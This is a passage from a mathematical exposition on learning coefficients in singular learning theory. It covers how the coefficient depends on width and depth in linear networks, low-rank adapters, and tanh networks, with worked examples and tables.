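| none, $M+N+H+r$ even | $\frac18\big[2(H+r)(M+N)-(M-N)^2-(H+r)^2\big]$ | 1 |
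| none, $M+N+H+r$ odd | the same plus $\frac18$ | 2 |
| output: $N-r>(M-r)+(H-r)$ | $\frac12\big[HM+r(N-H)\big]$ | 1 |
| input: $M-r>(N-r)+(H-r)$ | $\frac12\big[HN+r(M-H)\big]$ | 1 |
| hidden: $H-r>(M-r)+(N-r)$ | $\frac12MN$ | 1 |

Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, writes all of this as one formula:

$$\lambda=\frac12\min_{s}\Big\{r(M+N-r)+s(N-r)+(M-r-s)(H-r-s)\Big\},$$

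where $s$ runs over the whole numbers from 0 to the smaller of $M-r$ and $H-r$.

Each term counts conditions on the weights. In suitable coordinates for the inputs and outputs, $T$ is an $r\times r$ identity block surrounded by zeros. Near a perfect fit, the $r(M+N-r)$ entries of $AB$ in the first $r$ rows or the first $r$ columns can vary independently, and each adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. The remaining $(N-r)\times(M-r)$ block must be zero for a perfect fit. It can be written as $A'B'$, where $A'$ and $B'$ hold the weights of the redundant units.

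Requiring $B'$ to have rank $s$ imposes $(M-r-s)(H-r-s)$ conditions on $B'$. The product $A'B'$ is then zero if $A'$ sends the $s$-dimensional image of $B'$ to zero, which imposes $s(N-r)$ conditions on $A'$. The total is the codimension of one piece of the perfect-fit set, and half the smallest total over $s$ is the limit $C/2$ from the previous section. The tube argument shows that $\lambda$ is at most $C/2$, and the 2005 theorem shows that the two are equal.

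The total is a quadratic function of $s$. If no layer dominates, the minimum lies at a middle value of $s$. In that case, when $M+N+H+r$ is odd, two neighbouring values of $s$ tie for the minimum, so the multiplicity is 2. If one layer dominates, the minimum is at an end of the range, where $B'$ is zero, $A'$ is zero, or $B'$ has full rank $M-r$.

### The curve from $H=r$ to the ceiling

At $H=r$ the network has no redundant hidden units, and $\lambda=r(M+N-r)/2$. This equals $d/2-r^2/2$, because an invertible $r\times r$ change of basis in the hidden layer changes the weights but not the function. The next table gives the values for 10 inputs, 10 outputs and a true map of rank 2.

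| Hidden units $H$ | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 29 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 42 | 1 |
| 14 | 140 | 48 | 1 |
| 17 | 170 | 50 | 2 |
| 18 | 180 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |

The first redundant unit raises $\lambda$ by 4, whereas 20 new weights in a regular model would raise it by 10. This takes $\lambda$ above the limit $d_0/2$, which is 20 here. Later units add less and less, with the tenth hidden unit adding 2 and the seventeenth adding $1/2$. After that $\lambda$ stays at 50, which is $MN/2$.

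If $r$ is smaller than both $M$ and $N$, $\lambda$ reaches $MN/2$ at $H=M+N-r-1$, with multiplicity 2. For all $H \ge M+N-r$, $\lambda$ stays at $MN/2$ and the multiplicity is 1. If $r$ equals $M$ or $N$, $\lambda=MN/2$ at every width large enough for the network to compute the true map.

When the input and output sizes are very different, most of the curve is a straight line. With 10 inputs, 100 outputs and $r=2$, each redundant unit adds 4 to $\lambda$ until $H=93$, where $\lambda=472$. The curve then flattens and reaches its maximum of 500 at $H=107$.

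Bias terms do not change this behaviour. Aoyagi proves in the 2025 paper that adding biases to every layer of a linear network raises $\lambda$ by $N/2$ in total, at any width. The ceiling therefore rises to $N(M+1)/2$, half the number of coefficients in a linear regression with an intercept for each output.

### Why the ceiling is $MN/2$

A wide linear network is an ordinary linear regression $y=Cx$ written with more parameters than the $MN$ coefficients in $C$. When $C$ is free, the regression is a regular model with $\lambda=MN/2$. When $H\ge M$, the network's learning coefficient is at most $MN/2$, because it cannot exceed half the dimension of the function space.

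This doesn't explain why $\lambda$ reaches the ceiling so late. A network with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 10 hidden units can already compute every linear map, yet $\lambda$ is 37.5 when the true map is zero. Kurumadani uses networks with $M=N=H$ and a true map of zero to show that the upper bound in the 2026 paper can be too high. The bound is $M^2/2$, while the exact value is $3M^2/8$ for even $M$.

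The gap comes from perfect fits in which both matrices lose rank. If $B$ has full rank 10, all entries of $A$ must be zero, which imposes 100 conditions. Restricting $B$ to rank 5 imposes 25 conditions, and $A$ must then send a five-dimensional space to zero, which imposes 50 more. The total is 75, half of which is 37.5.

Lowering the rank of $B'$ requires more conditions as the network gets wider. Lowering it by one from its full value $M-r$ adds $H-M+1$ conditions and removes $N-r$. These numbers are equal at $H=M+N-r-1$, and at every larger width the first is greater. From that width on, the perfect fits with $B'$ of full rank determine $\lambda$, and near them the network behaves like the regression.

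The two-weight network $abx$ from the first section is the smallest example. It has $M=N=H=1$, and when the true function is zero, $H=M+N-r-1$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. The multiplicity is 2 because the prior density of the product $ab$ is infinite at zero. With a second hidden unit and standard normal priors on all four weights, the coefficient $c=a_1b_1+a_2b_2$ has density $\tfrac12e^{-|c|}$, which is finite at zero, so the multiplicity drops to 1.

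The same happens with matrices, where the network's prior on $AB$ has infinite density at $T$ whenever $\lambda$ is below $MN/2$. Narrow networks have such peaks at low-rank matrices. In a wide network with independent weights, each entry of $AB$ is a sum of many independent terms, so after rescaling the product is close to a matrix of Gaussian numbers, whose density has no such peaks.

### What the ceiling depends on

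The ceiling exists only because hidden units can cancel one another. Without cancellation, $A'B'$ would be zero only if each redundant unit had zero input weights or zero output weights. Each redundant unit would then add half the smaller of $M-r$ and $N-r$ to $\lambda$, however many there were. Hirose computes an upper bound from the exponents of the polynomial, ignoring its coefficients, and this bound grows in the same way. For $M=N=5$ and $r=2$, the exact $\lambda$ stays at 12.5 from $H=7$ onward, but Hirose's bound keeps rising by 1.5 per unit.

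In some models, units cannot cancel each other's contributions. One is non-negative matrix factorization, which analysts use to find purchasing patterns in tables of customers and products. Its weights must all be zero or positive, so if the true matrix is zero, each unit's contribution must be zero, and $\lambda = H\min(M,N)/2$. With $M=N=10$ and 100 units, $\lambda$ is 500, ten times the maximum for unrestricted weights.

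The ceiling also disappears when the training data include a target value for each hidden unit. For example, a network that grades arthritis from X-rays might be trained on a doctor's clinical findings as well as the grades. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, Hayashi and Sawada (2023) prove that such a network is regular, with $\lambda=H(M+N)/2$. Their proof treats the fitting pair $(A,B)$ as unique, which requires the rows of the true $B$ to be linearly independent and hence $H\le M$. With $M=N=H=10$, $\lambda$ is 100, twice its maximum when the hidden values are unobserved. Hayashi and Sawada also consider a network that predicts the $K$ clinical findings as extra outputs rather than in its hidden units. The 2005 formula then applies with $N+K$ outputs, and the ceiling is $M(N+K)/2$.

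### A simple true map gets no discount in a wide network

The ceiling $MN/2$ does not depend on the rank of the true map. The next table gives $\lambda$ for 10 inputs and 10 outputs.

| Rank $r$ of the true map | $H=r$ | $H=10$ | $H=20$ or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 50 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 8 | 48 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Once the learning coefficient reaches its ceiling, extra width has no effect to leading order. The coefficient is then the same for a true map of rank 2 as for one of rank 10. A hidden layer of exactly $r$ units keeps the full reduction in the coefficient that a low-rank true map allows, and a layer of intermediate width keeps part of it.

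For the linear network with two million weights from earlier sections, $\lambda$ is 5,000 for every true map. For a true map of rank 3, a network with the same 100 inputs and 100 outputs but only three hidden units has $\lambda=295.5$. With enough data, the narrower network's generalization error is about 17 times smaller.

In practice $r$ is unknown, and Hayashi and Sawada describe the choice of $H$ as a model selection problem. Comparing the free energies of networks of different widths can solve it when there are enough data. In the example with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, a network with one hidden unit cannot compute a map of rank 2, so its excess free energy grows in proportion to $n$. With two units the excess is about $18\log n$, and with three it is about $22\log n-\log\log n$. At $n=10{,}000$ the excess is about 35 lower with two units than with three, ignoring bounded terms, which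 strongly favours two.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for fine-tuning large networks, also trains a product of two matrices. It freezes a pretrained $N\times M$ weight matrix, adds a product $AB$ to it, and trains only $A$ and $B$. The number of columns of $A$, called the adapter rank, corresponds to $H$ and is usually far smaller than $M$ or $N$.

Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, derive $\lambda$ for an adapter in a single layer. They consider a network with one output and replace it by its linear approximation around the pretrained weights. On input $x$, an update $AB$ changes the output by $g(x)^{\top}AB\,h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of activations entering the layer and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the values leaving it. For a true update $T$ of rank $r$,

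$$K=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(g(x)^{\top}(AB-T)\,h(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

This depends on the $MN\times MN$ second-moment matrix of the products $g_i(x)h_j(x)$, which Ferry and colleagues call the forward-backward covariance. If it is positive definite, $K$ lies between two positive multiples of $\|AB-T\|^2$, and $\lambda$ equals the reduced-rank value. In that case, $\lambda$ levels off at $MN/2$ as the adapter rank grows.

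Realistic adapters are far from that point. Take a $768\times768$ matrix, the size in the language model RoBERTa. With an adapter rank of 8 and a true update of rank 8, the formula gives $\lambda = 6{,}112$, just below $d/2=6{,}144$. Raising the adapter rank to 16 with the same true update gives 9,144. Each surplus unit of rank adds about 379, roughly half of what its 1,536 parameters would add in a regular model. $\lambda$ reaches its maximum of 294,912 only at an adapter rank of 1,527.

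The pretrained network can lower these values. If the forward-backward covariance is singular, some nonzero updates have no effect on the output. The formula still holds if all of these have rank greater than $H+r$. Ferry and colleagues prove that otherwise $\lambda$ near the true update falls by at least $1/4$ for each independent direction in which the update can move, to first order, without changing the output.

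Their experiments gave estimates below the formula's value. In a small ReLU network with random frozen weights, 2,000 inputs and $H=r=2$, the gap grew with the depth of the adapted layer. For RoBERTa with adapter rank 8, they adapted one matrix at a time, using 512 sentence pairs. Every estimate was below 256, while the formula gives 6,112. The RoBERTa result is weak evidence about the limit of large $n$, because 512 examples with one output each can constrain at most 512 directions to first order. In a test that adapted networks from upright to rotated handwritten digits, the error of the linear approximation was small early in fine-tuning but eventually became as large as the change in the output.

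## Deepening a linear network

A deep linear network passes its input through $L$ weight matrices in a row:

$$y=W_LW_{L-1}\cdots W_1x+\text{noise}.$$

The network has $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and $L-1$ hidden layers, whose widths may differ. Its weight matrices multiply to a single $N\times M$ matrix, so it computes only linear maps. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, it computes all of them at every depth, and any change in $\lambda$ with depth comes from the parametrization alone. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, contrast this unchanging set of functions with the perfect-fit set, which becomes far more complicated with depth. With one matrix, the perfect-fit set is a single point, around which the loss forms an ordinary bowl. With two or more, it consists of many pieces of different dimensions that cross one another.

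### The formula for any depth

Aoyagi proved the formula for $\lambda$ at any depth in 2024, under the same assumptions as for one hidden layer. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found a simpler way to write it. Let the true map have rank $r$, and let every layer have at least $r$ units. A layer's spare width is its width minus $r$. Let $s_0\le s_1\le\dots\le s_L$ be the spare widths of all $L+1$ layers, including the input and the output.

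Only the narrowest layers affect $\lambda$. Let $\ell$ be the largest whole number between 1 and $L$ for which

$$s_0+s_1+\dots+s_\ell\ \ge\ \ell\,s_\ell .$$

The $\ell+1$ smallest spare widths enter the formula, and the others drop out. Let $S=s_0+\dots+s_\ell$ be their sum, and let $\phi$ be the fractional part of $S/\ell$, the amount by which it exceeds the whole number below it. Then

$$\lambda=\frac{r(M+N-r)}{2}+\frac14\Big[\frac{S^2}{\ell}-\sum_{i=0}^{\ell}s_i^2+\ell\,\phi(1-\phi)\Big],\qquad m=1+\ell^2\phi(1-\phi).$$

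The first term is the contribution to the learning coefficient from the part of the product that the true map uses, and it is the same at every depth. The bracket is the contribution from requiring the rest of the product to be zero. Its last term corrects for the rank of a matrix being a whole number, and is zero when $\ell$ divides $S$. The formula for the multiplicity $m$ is Aoyagi's. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi leave out the 1 when they translate it into their notation, which would give ordinary linear regression a multiplicity of zero.

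Take a network with 4 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 9 units, and 5 outputs, and let the true map have rank 1.

1. The spare widths are 3, 2, 8 and 4. Sorted, they are 2, 3, 4 and 8.
2. For $\ell=2$ the condition reads $2+3+4\ge2\cdot4$, which holds. For $\ell=3$ it reads $17\ge24$, which fails. So $\ell=2$, and the layer of 9 units has no effect.
3. The sum is $S=9$, and $S/\ell=4.5$, so $\phi=1/2$.
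4. The first term is $1\cdot(4+5-1)/2=4$. The bracket is $40.5-29+0.5=12$, a quarter of which is 3.

So $\lambda=7$, with multiplicity 2. The network has 84 weights, so a regular model of its size would have $\lambda=42$. Linear regression with 4 inputs and 5 outputs has $\lambda=10$.

The rule for $\ell$ must use the spare widths, which are the widths after subtracting $r$. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi define $\ell$ by the full widths, which is correct when the true map is zero but can be wrong otherwise. With 3 inputs, 6 hidden units, 3 outputs and $r=2$, the full widths give $\ell=2$ and $\lambda=4$, while the spare widths give $\ell=1$ and the correct value, $\lambda=4.5$.

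### Counting the ways to multiply to zero

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi showed that $\lambda$ equals half the codimension $C$ by computing $C$ independently, using topology and combinatorics, and then checking that it is twice Aoyagi's $\lambda$. This proves the equality but does not directly explain it. They expect, but have not proved, that the local learning coefficient at each perfect fit is also half the local codimension.

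The smallest example with matrices has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with a true map of zero. The perfect fits are the pairs of $2\times2$ matrices with $W_2W_1=0$, and they form three pieces. On one piece $W_1$ is zero and on another $W_2$ is zero, and each of these imposes 4 conditions. On the third piece both matrices have rank 1 and $W_2$ sends the image of $W_1$ to zero. Each rank requirement imposes 1 condition and the alignment adds 1 more, for a total of 3. The third piece has the fewest conditions, so it is the largest, and Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, call it the main reason for the product to vanish. It gives $\lambda=3/2$, compared with $d/2=4$.

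The label "mildly singular" can apply to a very flat loss, because flatness does not by itself produce a small $\lambda$. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the weights, and when the true map is zero, $K$ grows only like the $2L$-th power of the distance from the point where all weights are zero. A ball of radius $\varepsilon^{1/(2L)}$ around that point has volume of order $\varepsilon^{d/(2L)}$, which proves only that $\lambda\le d/(2L)$. When every layer has 10 units, this bound is 50 at every depth, the same as for a single matrix. The true values of $\lambda$ are smaller because the set of perfect fits is large. In the network of squared units with fixed output weights, by contrast, the zero point was the only perfect fit, and its flatness cut $\lambda$ to half of $C/2$.

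Terpai (2026), in *A note on numerical symmetry of the product-zero variety*, counts the conditions for a chain of any length by following the rank of the partial products. Suppose the product of the first $i-1$ matrices has rank $p$, and the next matrix must lower the rank to $\rho$. Only its action on the $p$-dimensional image matters, and there it acts as a $q \times p$ matrix, where $q$ is the number of units in the next layer. Requiring this matrix to have rank $\rho$ imposes $(p-\rho)(q-\rho)$ conditions. The codimension is the smallest total number of conditions along the chain, over all ways of lowering the rank to zero.

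### The order of the layers does not matter

If the true map is zero, rearranging the $L+1$ widths in any order leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. A network with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 3 outputs has 10 weights, while one with 2 inputs, 3 hidden units and 2 outputs has 12. Their perfect-fit sets have different numbers of pieces, but $\lambda=2$ for both. If the true map is not zero, the term $r(M+N-r)/2$ depends on the input and output widths but not on the hidden widths, so only the hidden layers can be reordered freely. With 10 inputs, 20 outputs and a true map of rank 2, hidden layers of 5 and then 100 units give 2,550 weights. The reverse order gives 1,600 weights, but $\lambda=40$ in both cases.

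Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found this symmetry surprising and proved it with equivariant cohomology, a tool from topology. They expected an elementary proof to exist, and Terpai found one. It is enough to show that the symmetry holds when two neighbouring widths are swapped. Terpai rewrites the conditions for two successive drops in rank as the sum of a convex function at two whole numbers with a fixed total. The sum is smallest when the two numbers are as close to equal as the widths allow, and this minimum is the same for either order of the widths. Terpai notes that the argument gives no deep reason for the symmetry. Since the argument needs only convexity, the symmetry may hold for other kinds of model.

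### The integer program

Because the order is free, we can put the narrowest layer first and sort the rest by width. Let $e_i$ be the rank lost at the $i$-th matrix of this sorted chain. The rank starts at $s_0$ and must end at zero, so the $e_i$ are whole numbers, none of them negative, that add up to $s_0$. Terpai's count then becomes

$$\min_{e}\ \sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i\big(e_1+\dots+e_i+s_i-s_0\big),$$

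which is the quadratic integer program of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. Half the minimum is the part of $\lambda$ that depends on the hidden layers.

Completing the square shows how the minimum behaves. Twice the sum equals

$$s_0^2+\sum_{i=1}^{L}(e_i+s_i-s_0)^2-\sum_{i=1}^{L}(s_i-s_0)^2 ,$$

and only the middle term depends on the choice of $e$. Picture $L$ columns of heights $s_1,\dots,s_L$ and a supply of $s_0$ blocks to stack on them. The cheapest arrangement makes the tops of the columns as level as possible. If the blocks could be divided, they would fill the low columns up to a common height of $S/\ell$ and leave every column taller than that bare. This is where the rule for $\ell$ comes from. The term with $\phi$ is the extra cost of whole blocks when the common height is not a whole number. In the example with 84 weights, two blocks go onto columns of heights 3, 4 and 8. Either both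 go on the first column, or one goes on each of the first two. The two arrangements tie at a cost of 6 conditions, which contributes the 3 found above.

A new layer at least as wide as the others adds a column at the end of the row. Leaving that column bare keeps the total unchanged, so the new minimum cannot be higher than the old one. It can be lower only if the new column is shorter than $S/\ell$. The minimum also cannot rise if the new layer is narrower but has at least $r$ units. We can take the widths in any order, so we can place this layer last in Terpai's count, after the rank has reached zero, where it adds nothing.

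Adding a layer therefore never raises $\lambda$. A single matrix has $\lambda=MN/2$, and every deep linear network can be built from one by adding hidden layers. So $\lambda\le MN/2$ for every linear network that can compute the true map, whatever its widths and depth.

### Equal widths

Suppose all $L+1$ layers have the same width $w$. All columns then start at the same height, $w-r$, and there are $w-r$ blocks to place on them. The cost is

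$$\tfrac12\Big[(w-r)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{L}e_i^2\Big],$$

which is smallest when the blocks are spread evenly. For width 10 and a true map of zero, two matrices share the loss of rank as 5 and 5, which gives the 75 conditions counted in the previous section. Three matrices share it as 3, 3 and 4, at a cost of 67. With ten matrices, each loses one unit of rank. The first must be singular, which is 1 condition. The second must lose one more dimension on a nine-dimensional image, which is 2 conditions, and so on up to 10. The total is $1+2+\dots+10=55$, against 100 for setting a single matrix to zero.

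| Matrices $L$ | $d/2$ | $\lambda$, rank 0 | $m$ | $\lambda$, rank 2 | $m$ | $\lambda$, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 37.5 | 1 | 42 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 33.5 | 3 | 39.5 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 30 | 1 | 37.5 | 7 | 50 |
| 8 | 400 | 28.5 | 13 | 36 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 27.5 | 1 | 36 | 17 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 27.5 | 901 | 36 | 737 | 50 |

Once there are as many matrices as blocks, no matrix needs to lose more than one unit of rank, and further depth cannot improve on that. From $L=w-r$ onward,

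$$\lambda=\frac{r(2w-r)}{2}+\frac{(w-r)(w-r+1)}{4}.$$

If the true map has full rank, $\lambda=w^2/2$ at every depth. If the true map is zero, $\lambda$ falls to $w(w+1)/4$ as depth grows. This limit is slightly more than half the value for a single matrix, so depth at most about halves the coefficient. At width 100, the coefficient falls from 5,000 to 2,525, and reaches that value only at 100 matrices and a million weights. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi conclude informally that the codimension depends mainly on the width and is not very sensitive to the depth.

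### The multiplicity keeps growing

Once $L$ exceeds $w-r$, the learning coefficient stays constant, but the multiplicity grows by $w-r$ with each added layer. There are then more matrices than units of rank to lose, and many ways to choose which matrices lose them. With 100 matrices of width 10 and a true map of zero, the multiplicity is 901, and the perfect-fit set has about 17 trillion pieces of the largest dimension, one for each choice of 10 matrices out of 100.

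This matters for any real amount of data because the free energy contains $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$. For that network, these two terms equal $27.5\log n-900\log\log n$, which is negative until $n$ reaches about $10^{73}$. The complexity penalty with the random fluctuations averaged out, $-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi$, can never be negative, so the bounded remainder must be large at every feasible sample size. As a result, $\lambda$ alone does not predict the free energy or the generalization error.

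A chain of single weights, $f(x)=a_1a_2\cdots a_Lx$, makes the effect explicit. Let each weight be uniform between $-1$ and $1$. Then $-\log|a_i|$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the probability that the slope $a_1\cdots a_L$ is at most $s$ in size is

$$s\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\frac{(\log(1/s))^k}{k!}.$$

With $L=2$, this is the formula found earlier for the network $abx$. When the true function is zero, $\lambda=1/2$ at every depth and the multiplicity is $L$. The prior probability that the slope is within 0.01 of zero is 1% with one weight, 5.6% with two and 98% with ten. The ten-weight network therefore has almost no complexity penalty at $n=10{,}000$, even though $\lambda\log n=\frac12\log n$ is 4.6.

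In exchange, depth raises the free energy for other true functions. If the true slope is 0.5, $\lambda$ is again $1/2$ at every depth and the multiplicity is 1, so the two leading terms of the free energy are the same for one weight as for ten. But the prior density at 0.5 is $1/2$ for one weight and about $5\times10^{-8}$ for ten. This adds about 16 to the deeper network's free energy, more than twice $\frac12\log n$ at a million examples. A prior with larger weights would move this increase to other slopes but could not remove it, because the total prior probability is always 1.

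### Wide hidden layers and bottlenecks

Depth lowers $\lambda$ only if the hidden layers are fairly narrow. If every hidden layer has at least $M+N-r-1$ units, $\lambda=MN/2$ at every depth. In the picture with the blocks, the hidden layers are then columns so tall that using them doesn't lower $\lambda$. A network with one hidden layer reaches its maximum $\lambda$ at this same width, which is 19 units for 10 inputs, 10 outputs and a true map of zero.

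Between these cases the gain is partial. The next table gives $\lambda$ for 10 inputs, 10 outputs and a true map of zero, with all hidden layers equally wide.

| Hidden width | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 30, falling to 27.5 |
| 15 | 47 | 46 | 45.5 | 45 |
| 19 or more | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

At the other extreme, one layer may have exactly $r$ units. Then $s_0=0$, there are no blocks to place, and

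$$\lambda=\frac{r(M+N-r)}{2},\qquad m=1,$$

whatever the other layers look like. Aoyagi states this case separately. It is the smallest value that any depth or width allows, since the remaining part of the formula is never negative. Consider a network with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 1,000, 2 and 1,000 units, and 10 outputs. It has 24,000 weights, but for a true map of rank 2 its $\lambda$ is 18. This is below the limit $d_0/2$, which is 20, whereas the networks of constant width 10 remain well above it at every depth. A bottleneck also removes the growing multiplicity.

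### Does the fall with depth explain why deep networks work?

Aoyagi (2025) concludes that the divergence between the true distribution and the model's predictions decreases as layers are added, and calls this one of the theoretical reasons why deep linear networks are effective. The underlying inequality holds because adding a layer never raises $\lambda$, but how much it explains depends on when $\lambda$ falls rather than staying the same.

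Adding layers to a linear network lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$ only if the truth is a linear map of less than full rank and the hidden layers are narrower than $M+N-r-1$. If the truth has full rank, a single matrix has the same coefficient as a chain of a hundred matrices. If the truth is not linear, no linear network can compute it, and the error that remains after unlimited data is the same at every depth that allows all linear maps. The first hidden layer lowers $\lambda$ the most. For width 10 and a zero map, it lowers $\lambda$ from 50 to 37.5, and the next eight layers together lower it by another 10.

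Even where adding layers lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$, narrowing one layer can lower it more. Suppose the network has 10 inputs and 10 outputs and the true map has rank 2. With eight or more matrices and hidden layers of width 10, $\lambda$ is 36. With a single hidden layer, it is 29 for 5 units and 18 for 2 units. A statistician who suspects that the true map has low rank would therefore do better to narrow one layer than to add more layers.

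Aoyagi also writes that the theoretical values explain double descent, the pattern in which the error on new data rises as a model grows and then falls again. The formula doesn't show this pattern in either width or depth. Adding units to a hidden layer never lowers $\lambda$, and adding layers never raises it. In practice, double descent usually involves models with about as many parameters as examples, far from the regime where $\lambda/n$ describes the error.

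The result is also about Bayesian prediction, and depth affects networks trained by gradient descent differently. *Singular Value Decomposition and Gradient Descent in Linear Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Shimizu and Aoyagi, 2025) compares how one matrix and a product of two matrices learn the same map. One matrix learns every direction of the map at the same exponential rate. The product, starting from small weights, learns a direction of strength $s$ along an S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to $s$. If the starting strength is 0.001, the product learns half of a direction of strength 1 after about 3.5 units of time, and half of one of strength 0.1 after about 23. The single matrix learns half of each after about 0.7 units. Stopping the two-matrix network's training early therefore gives a map of low rank.

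Shimizu and Aoyagi also inserted eight $256\times256$ linear layers into an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and trained it on 18 pictures of dogs and 18 of cats. The compressed codes varied in fewer directions than without the extra layers. This agrees with the Bayesian result that depth favours low rank, but the cause here is the speed of training rather than the volume of good parameters. The experiment is too small to show that the preference for low rank improves predictions.

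Gradient descent can also lose the advantage altogether. *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Fukumizu, 1998) reports strong overtraining, in which error on new data rose as training continued, in linear networks with more hidden units than the true map required. The Bayesian average has no training time, so $\lambda$ does not capture this effect.

Adding layers to a linear network does not let it represent any new functions. The extra layers only shift the prior probability among the $N\times M$ matrices that one layer could already represent, toward those of low rank. In networks with activation functions, each layer transforms the previous layer's output nonlinearly, so extra layers can let the network represent new functions.

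## Widening a network with a smooth activation function

A network with an activation function applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the total input of each hidden unit. With one hidden layer of $H$ units, output $j$ of the network is

$$f_j(x,w)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{jh}\,\sigma(b_h\cdot x),$$

where $b_h$ is the list of $M$ weights into unit $h$ and $a_{jh}$ is the weight from unit $h$ to output $j$. The number of parameters is $H(M+N)$, as in a linear network of the same shape. A common smooth choice for $\sigma$ is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $1$.

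The learning coefficient of a linear network stops growing because the function space has only $MN$ dimensions. A tanh network's function space has infinitely many dimensions, because the functions $\tanh(bx)$ for different positive $b$ are linearly independent. The limit $D/2$ therefore does not constrain $\lambda$, and whether $\lambda$ stays bounded as $H$ grows depends on how the network's units combine near the perfect fits.

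### One input, one output and a true function of zero

Take $M=N=1$ and a true function of zero, so that the network must learn to output nothing. The Taylor series of tanh contains every odd power and no even one:

$$\tanh(z)=z-\tfrac13z^3+\tfrac{2}{15}z^5-\dots$$

Substituting $z=b_hx$ and adding up the units gives

$$f(x,w)=g_1x-\tfrac13g_3x^3+\tfrac2{15}g_5x^5-\dots,\qquad g_p=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_hb_h^{\,p}.$$

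The powers of $x$ are linearly independent, so the network computes zero only if every $g_p$ is zero. Only the first $H$ of these sums matter. The squares $b_1^2,\dots,b_H^2$ are the roots of a polynomial of degree $H$, and that polynomial expresses each later sum as a combination of the $H$ sums before it. Near the point where all weights are zero, $K$ therefore lies between two positive multiples of

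$$g_1^2+g_3^2+\dots+g_{2H-1}^2 .$$

$K$ is small if all $H$ output weights, or all $H$ input weights, are of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Either region has volume of order $\varepsilon^{H/2}$, so $\lambda\le H/2$. Making the input weights only moderately small gives a much smaller upper bound, because the high powers $b_h^{\,p}$ are then tiny and the output weights need to cancel only in the few sums with low powers.

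### Deriving the square-root law

We can find the best compromise by restricting every input weight to a size of order $\varepsilon^t$, for some $t$ between 0 and $1/2$, and computing the volume of the good parameters in that region.

1. The confinement has prior probability of order $\varepsilon^{Ht}$, since there are $H$ input weights.
2. In this region, $g_p$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{pt}$. For $K\le\varepsilon$ it must be at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which happens automatically if $pt\ge1/2$.
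3. If $pt<1/2$, the sum $g_p$ must be smaller than its typical size by a factor $\varepsilon^{1/2-pt}$. Because $g_p$ is linear in the output weights, a fraction of them of this same order qualifies. For typical input weights, the conditions on different sums are independent, so their fractions multiply.

Adding the exponents gives

$$E(t)=Ht+\sum_{\substack{p\ \text{odd}\\ pt<1/2}}\Big(\tfrac12-pt\Big).$$

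If $k$ sums still contribute to $E(t)$, their powers are $1,3,\dots,2k-1$, which add up to $k^2$, so $E(t)=\tfrac k2+(H-k^2)\,t$. As $t$ increases, the sums stop contributing one after another, so $k$ falls. $E(t)$ therefore decreases while $k^2>H$ and increases once $k^2<H$. Its minimum is at $t=1/(4k+2)$, where $k$ is the integer part of $\sqrt H$. The table shows this calculation for 100 hidden units.

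| $t$ | Sums that still need attention | Exponent from input weights | Exponent from the sums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 16.7 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| 1/22 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 1/42 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 1/82 | 20 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Inserting the best $t$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{H+k^2+k}{4k+2},\qquad k=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor .$$

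The argument proves only that $\lambda$ is at most this value, because it measures the volume in one region. Aoyagi and Watanabe, in *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation*, resolved the singularities and found that the exact learning coefficient equals this value. The formula equals $\sqrt H/2$ when $H$ is a perfect square and is otherwise smaller than $\sqrt H/2$ by less than 0.05.

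| Hidden units $H$ | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 2 |

The second row is the four-parameter network from Watanabe's early paper. When the width is a perfect square, $E(t)$ is constant between two neighbouring breakpoints, so a range of input-weight sizes gives the minimum, and the multiplicity is 2.

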